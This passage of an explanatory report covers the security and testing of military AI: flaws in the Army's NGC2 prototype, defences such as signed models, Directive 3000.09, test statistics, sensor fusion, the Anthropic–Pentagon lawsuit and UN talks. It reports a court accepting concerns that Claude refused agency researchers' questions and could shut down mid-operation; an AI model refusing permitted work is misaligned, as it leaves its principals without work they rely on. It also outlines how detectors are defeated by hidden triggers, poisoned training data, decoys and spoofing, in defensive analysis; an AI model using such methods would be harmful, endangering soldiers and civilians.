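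On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo about an early NGC2 prototype. According to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the memo identified critical failings in basic security controls. *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The memo recommended treating the prototype as a "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

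Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of press reports, adds that any authorised user could see all the data, that the system kept no record of activity, and that several outside companies' applications had serious weaknesses. The missing record may be the worst of these flaws for a network that handles targets, because if someone changed the position of an enemy gun, the Army might be unable to find out who did it or which other positions were wrong.

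Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version of the system (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said his staff had worked with the developer to reduce the risks (Collins, 2025). He also said that most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work (Particle.news).

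The memo and the replies can both be accurate. An early review is meant to find faults, and missing access controls are often quick to add. But the same Army office wrote the memo and vouched for the repairs, and the companies had contracts at stake, so an outside test would be better evidence that the repairs worked. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress was considering holding back half of the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked.

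The Army went ahead, and in June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of the network's shared data system, with Palantir as a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) puts the ten-year contract at up to $20 billion. By August the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said they scanned and reviewed every application's code before allowing it onto the network, and kept scanning it while it was in use.

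### What the defences can stop

The usual defences deal with different attacks, and each leaves a way round.

| Defence | Helps against | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software | Changes to an update or model file on its way to the weapon | Tampering before the maker signs it |
| Encrypted storage | Copying files from a captured weapon | An opponent who obtains the key |
| Records of training data | Later changes to pictures or labels | Pictures that were misleading from the start |
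| Separated networks | An intruder moving from one system to another | Infected maintenance equipment and insiders |
| Monitoring | Intruders who are already inside | Attacks that look like normal use |

To sign a file, the maker calculates a short fingerprint of it and seals the fingerprint with a secret key that only the maker has. The weapon calculates the fingerprint again and checks it against the seal. If anyone has changed even one number in the model, the two do not match and the weapon can reject the file. The weapon needs only a public key for this check, so capturing a weapon does not let an opponent forge updates. But a signature shows only who released a file, and a signed file can still be unsafe. SolarWinds signed its altered update, and a maker could also sign a model with a hidden trigger.

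Encrypting the model is harder than encrypting a document because the weapon must carry the key in flight to decrypt and use the model. A designer can store the key in a chip that erases it when the power fails or someone opens the case, which would have made the Molniya's files much harder to read. Keys can also prevent a weapon's owner from using it. In February 2024, testers of the Small Diameter Bomb II cancelled two attempts because they could not load the right keys, and DOT&E still calls the process error-prone.

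Records of who collected, labelled and changed each training picture are mainly useful after someone discovers bad data. If a contractor turns out to have mislabelled pictures, engineers can use the records to find which models were trained on them, then retrain those models without the bad data. The records cannot show that a picture is genuine and correctly labelled.

Separating networks conflicts with the purpose of a system like NGC2, which is to connect everything. An alternative, zero trust, assumes that an intruder is already inside and checks every request for data, wherever it comes from. DOT&E reported from its 2022 assessments that even partial use of this approach could help units carry on under attack if they had well-trained defenders. The 2025 prototype did nearly the opposite, giving every authorised user open access.

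Monitoring has improved since the case of the warning light that was always red. In a recent NGC2 test, Axios reports, software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. Automatic isolation is fast, but a false alarm in battle would take a working tool away from soldiers, and an opponent might learn to trigger one. Some soldiers at the exercise had already lost parts of the network for a while because of ordinary connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

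Monitoring a computer does not reveal whether the model on it still recognises tanks. A crew could check this before each mission by running the detector on a few dozen trusted pictures and comparing the scores with earlier ones. This would expose a raised threshold or a badly damaged model within seconds, but would miss a hidden trigger unless one of the pictures contained the mark.

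## Testing autonomous weapons against an adaptive enemy: US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires the armed forces to test autonomous weapons against an enemy who is trying to defeat them, whether by hacking, jamming or decoys. It does not set a number of tests or a pass mark. Testers can use statistics to work out both, but only for the conditions they include in the tests.

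### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, so a person need not approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor mentions a "human in the loop".

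Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, who change their methods once they see how the weapon behaves. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. Testers must repeatedly check during development that the weapon resists hacking, and any AI it uses must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data.

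Under the 2012 version, testing would "ensure" all this. Scharre (2023), of the Washington research institute CNAS, calls the newer phrase, "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. The 2023 text is stricter in other ways, since it adds the limit on area and specifies that adversaries will be using "realistic and practicable countermeasures", where the 2012 text mentioned only the adversaries.

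The confidence required depends on the harm a failure could do, and the directive leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that occasionally hits the wrong object can comply.

Most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before full development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone with target lock, must be tested but are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has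 used armed drones.

### New orders and a smaller test office

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders. Trump's memorandum also calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and tells agencies to test it for security and reliability. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) adds that the AI must respect the chain of command.

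Two months earlier the Pentagon had approved new, unpublished guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it.

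The directive requires DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, to set standards for realistic tests and judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. GAO found that the cuts had limited the office's oversight.

Hegseth wants autonomous weapons to reach soldiers faster. On 30 September 2026 he started Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and makes one joint task force responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command authority over operational tests. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets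 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

Combining testing with deployment would let testers hear quickly about a new Russian jammer or a striped truck, but people under pressure to field a weapon would also be judging whether it was ready.

A separate memo on defences against drones shows what faster approval can involve. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse another service's test results when commanders face the same threat, and cannot repeat a safety review unless a "material change" creates a new risk. These rules make sense for checking that a launcher won't explode in storage, but they are riskier for recognition software, which can fail when the enemy changes something. It is unclear whether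 such a change would count as material.

### How many successes are enough

In a demonstration test, the testers decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. The simplest version allows none. If a weapon's true reliability is R, the chance that it succeeds in n independent trials in a row is Rⁿ. The testers want this chance to be small for any weapon that falls short of the requirement. If they want confidence C, they need

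Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up. To show 90% reliability with 90% confidence, n is ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or 21.9, so the weapon must succeed 22 times out of 22. Stricter requirements quickly become expensive:

| Reliability to show | Trials for 90% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

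An army can afford 299 launches of a $6,000 drone such as the Hornet, which would cost about $1.8 million. The same number of launches with a $1 million missile would cost $299 million.

Here, 90% confidence means that a weapon with less than 90% reliability would pass all 22 trials less than one time in ten. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If a manufacturer submits ten bad designs, one of them may well get through.

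Many good weapons also fail the test. One with a true reliability of 95% has a 32% chance of succeeding 22 times in a row. If one failure is allowed, the same guarantee requires 38 trials, and the 95% weapon passes 43% of the time. More trials therefore protect the manufacturer as well as the buyer, although officials in a hurry may consider only the delay.

The testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If a drone attacks 299 tanks on an empty range and hits them all, the trials are strong evidence that it hits tanks, but they don't test what it does when it sees a tractor. To show with 95% confidence that it attacks fewer than one tractor in 1,000, the testers would need 2,995 encounters with tractors and no attacks. Nobody will fly that many trials, so much of this work has to use recorded video, which tests the recognition software but not the whole weapon.

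### Why a result lapses

The formula holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. In war, the enemy chooses some of those conditions. A drone that passes 299 trials in clear air may still fail in smoke. Its test result would still be correct for clear air, much as Excalibur's 97% was correct for a proving ground in Arizona.

Testers can add smoke, but each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five countermeasures make 60 combinations. Running 299 trials of each would take 17,940 launches. Spreading 299 trials evenly over the 60 combinations leaves about five for each, and five successes in five trials show only that reliability in that combination is above about 55%, at 95% confidence. An opponent needs only one combination in which the weapon fails, and it may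 be one that nobody had thought of when the tests began.

A new model also makes the old result lapse, because retraining for new conditions can make a detector worse in the old ones. The airframe, motor and fuse have not changed, so their results still hold, but the testers have to measure recognition again. (A mathematical certificate of robustness lapses in the same way.)

The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, operating environment or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "substantially differ" from those approved earlier. Commanders and programme offices must also watch for changes that call for more testing. But a difference triggers a new review only if it falls outside the original approval, so a broadly worded approval could cover many new models and places.

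Thorough testing delays the use of a retrained model. American staff retrained Maven's detectors overnight, but testing with 299 launches at 20 a day would take 15 days. A reasonable compromise is to run the new model overnight on recordings from every earlier test, then make a few live flights in the new conditions. This would catch most losses of accuracy in earlier conditions, but it would give much weaker evidence about the new conditions, which were the reason for retraining.

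### Several sensors and one shared cause

Adding a second sensor can make a weapon harder to defeat. If a thermal camera and a radar each miss 10% of targets, and their misses are independent, only 1% of targets (0.10 × 0.10) will be missed by both.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that a fifth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both sensors, such as a hill in the way. The shared cause then makes both miss 2% of the time. Each sensor also misses 8% of targets for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. The total is

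0.02 + 0.0064 ≈ 2.6%

A third sensor with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.05%, compared with 0.1% if all three were independent, because most of the remaining risk would come from the weakness they share.

These figures cover failures that happen by chance. An opponent looks for a cause that makes both sensors fail and tries to produce it every time. Smoke made to block both visible and infrared light defeats two kinds of camera at once. A heated inflatable tank with a radar reflector could deceive both a thermal camera and a radar, even though they rely on different physics. Two sensors may also share a power supply, a computer or a set of training images, and an intruder who alters the program that combines their results need not tamper with either sensor.

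Error rates also depend on the rule for combining the sensors. The 1% figure assumes that the weapon accepts a target if either sensor reports it. This rule also lets through the false alarms of both sensors. The next table assumes that each sensor misses 10% of real targets and wrongly accepts 2% of other objects, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Real targets missed | Other objects accepted |
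|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 2% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1% | 4% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Requiring both sensors to agree makes a weapon much safer to use near civilians, because a decoy or a tractor would have to look like a target to both. But the opponent can then stop an attack by blinding only one. A third sensor lets a designer reduce both mistaken attacks and missed targets, but it adds weight and cost, and a cheap drone may have room for only one sensor.

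### Can anyone predict how a weapon will do in battle?

In a 2025 report for CSIS, Carol Kuntz argued that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its AI will be. The evidence from radar recognition supports her, because high scores in familiar settings did not predict the low scores in new ones. Engineers can use the equations of airflow to calculate how a wing will behave at a speed nobody has flown, but they have no comparable equation for predicting a detector's score in Ukraine from its score in Arizona.

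Simulation is one proposed way to fill the gap. A computer can run a million engagements for less than the price of one missile, including some too dangerous to stage. But the simulation covers only the enemy tricks and sensor faults that programmers put into it, and its results can differ from filmed ones, as the Adelaide patch experiment showed. Testers can check the simulation by flying perhaps 30 of the engagements for real. If it predicts 27 hits and the drones score 18, they should not trust its other results.

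Red teams can find attacks that the programmers did not imagine, but failing to find an attack does not show that none exists. Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and the other finds ten, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 20. The teams have found 14, leaving about six. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find.

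Limits on place and time seem more promising, because they reduce the damage from errors that nobody predicted. If a detector reports one false target in every 50 square kilometres, a drone that searches 100 square kilometres will report two per flight on average. A drone that searches only two square kilometres around a known tank column will average one in every 25 flights. An officer can also check a small area for civilians shortly before the launch. However, if an enemy spoofs the satellite navigation that keeps the drone inside the boundary, the drone may search the wrong area unless it checks its position by other means.

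Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that the right comparison is with people, who make terrible mistakes of their own. American pilots attacked the refugee convoy near Djakovica without any help from a learned model. This is a fair point, and it would be wrong to demand perfection from software while accepting human error. But the comparison has to include deception. Imagine that pilots choose a wrong target 3% of the time and software only 1% of the time in ordinary tests. If the enemy can deceive the software in one engagement out of five, and it then errs 20% of the time, its overall error rate is 4.8%. (The pilots would do worse against deception too, so the testers should measure both.)

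Copies of a model also share its mistakes. A tired pilot may misread one scene, but a thousand drones running the same software may all misread a new type of bus on the same morning. Even if the drones have a lower average error rate than pilots, their worst day could be much worse than the pilots' worst day.

None of these replies gives the Pentagon the prediction that Kuntz says it lacks. They suggest ways to use a weapon more safely without that prediction, which may be enough for a drone attacking a tank column in open desert but not for a drone searching for trucks in a city.

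### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its military contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons. Hegseth answered that the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

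The talks failed, and on 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Anthropic sued. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down Hegseth's ban under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's wider ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's ban under the other law by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

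Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The law in the San Francisco case required the supplier to have a bad motive, and Lin found none. The majority in Washington held that the second law required only a reasonable fear of risk, while the dissenting judge thought it also required malice. The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

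Both sides were therefore worried about reliability. Anthropic feared a weapon that attacks when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon feared software that stops when soldiers depend on it. A demonstration test could measure either failure, but neither side appears to have published one. The courts did not have to decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon, so the ruling for the Pentagon is no evidence that it was. Anthropic's refusal is only modest evidence that Claude was unfit, because the company knows its models well but gave no failure rate.

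Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

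### The UN talks

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 they adopted a set of guiding principles, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022). Under one of them, countries developing or acquiring these weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists might get hold of the weapons.

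The principle is not legally binding and sets no test. Countries that follow it need only consider these safeguards. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, noted that the 2019 list added just one paragraph to the 2018 draft. Directive 3000.09 goes further by requiring tests against hacking and spoofing, but it applies only to the United States, which can rewrite it.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so one objection could have blocked the plan.

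The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), however, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

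The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. Such a ban would need a standard for predictability. Many weapons would meet a standard that covered only ordinary conditions, but few weapons with learned detectors could meet one that also covered an enemy trying to deceive them, at least with the testing methods available now.

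### Who answers for a deceived weapon

Suppose an army sends a drone to attack vehicles at a fuel depot. The enemy spoofs the drone's navigation, so it searches a village instead and kills three people in a van. The army launched the drone but did not intend this result.

War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. A commander who had good reason to think that the drone would stay at the depot has probably committed no crime, and neither has the programmer. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners call this an accountability gap and see it as a reason for a treaty. The United States holds that existing law is sufficient. Under the directive, the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, whatever the software does. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. That may be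 little comfort to the families, because an army can reject a claim, as the Syrian olive worker Barakat found.

The enemy's responsibility depends on what it was trying to do. The law of war permits camouflage, decoys and false signals, and an army that jams an incoming drone is defending itself. If its soldiers deliberately steer the drone into a village, there is a strong case that they are the attackers. Responsibility is harder to judge when a spoofer diverts every drone two kilometres east and nobody has checked what is there. Lawyers could reasonably argue that both armies failed to take enough care.

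Whether a commander is to blame depends largely on what they could have foreseen, so test records would be important evidence. If a report shows that spoofing moved the drone by two kilometres in eight trials out of 20, an officer who launches it near a village has little excuse. If nobody tested it against spoofing, everyone involved can say that the error was a surprise, which protects the people who skipped the tests. That defence should be hard to sustain, because the UN principle and the American directive both name spoofing as a danger.
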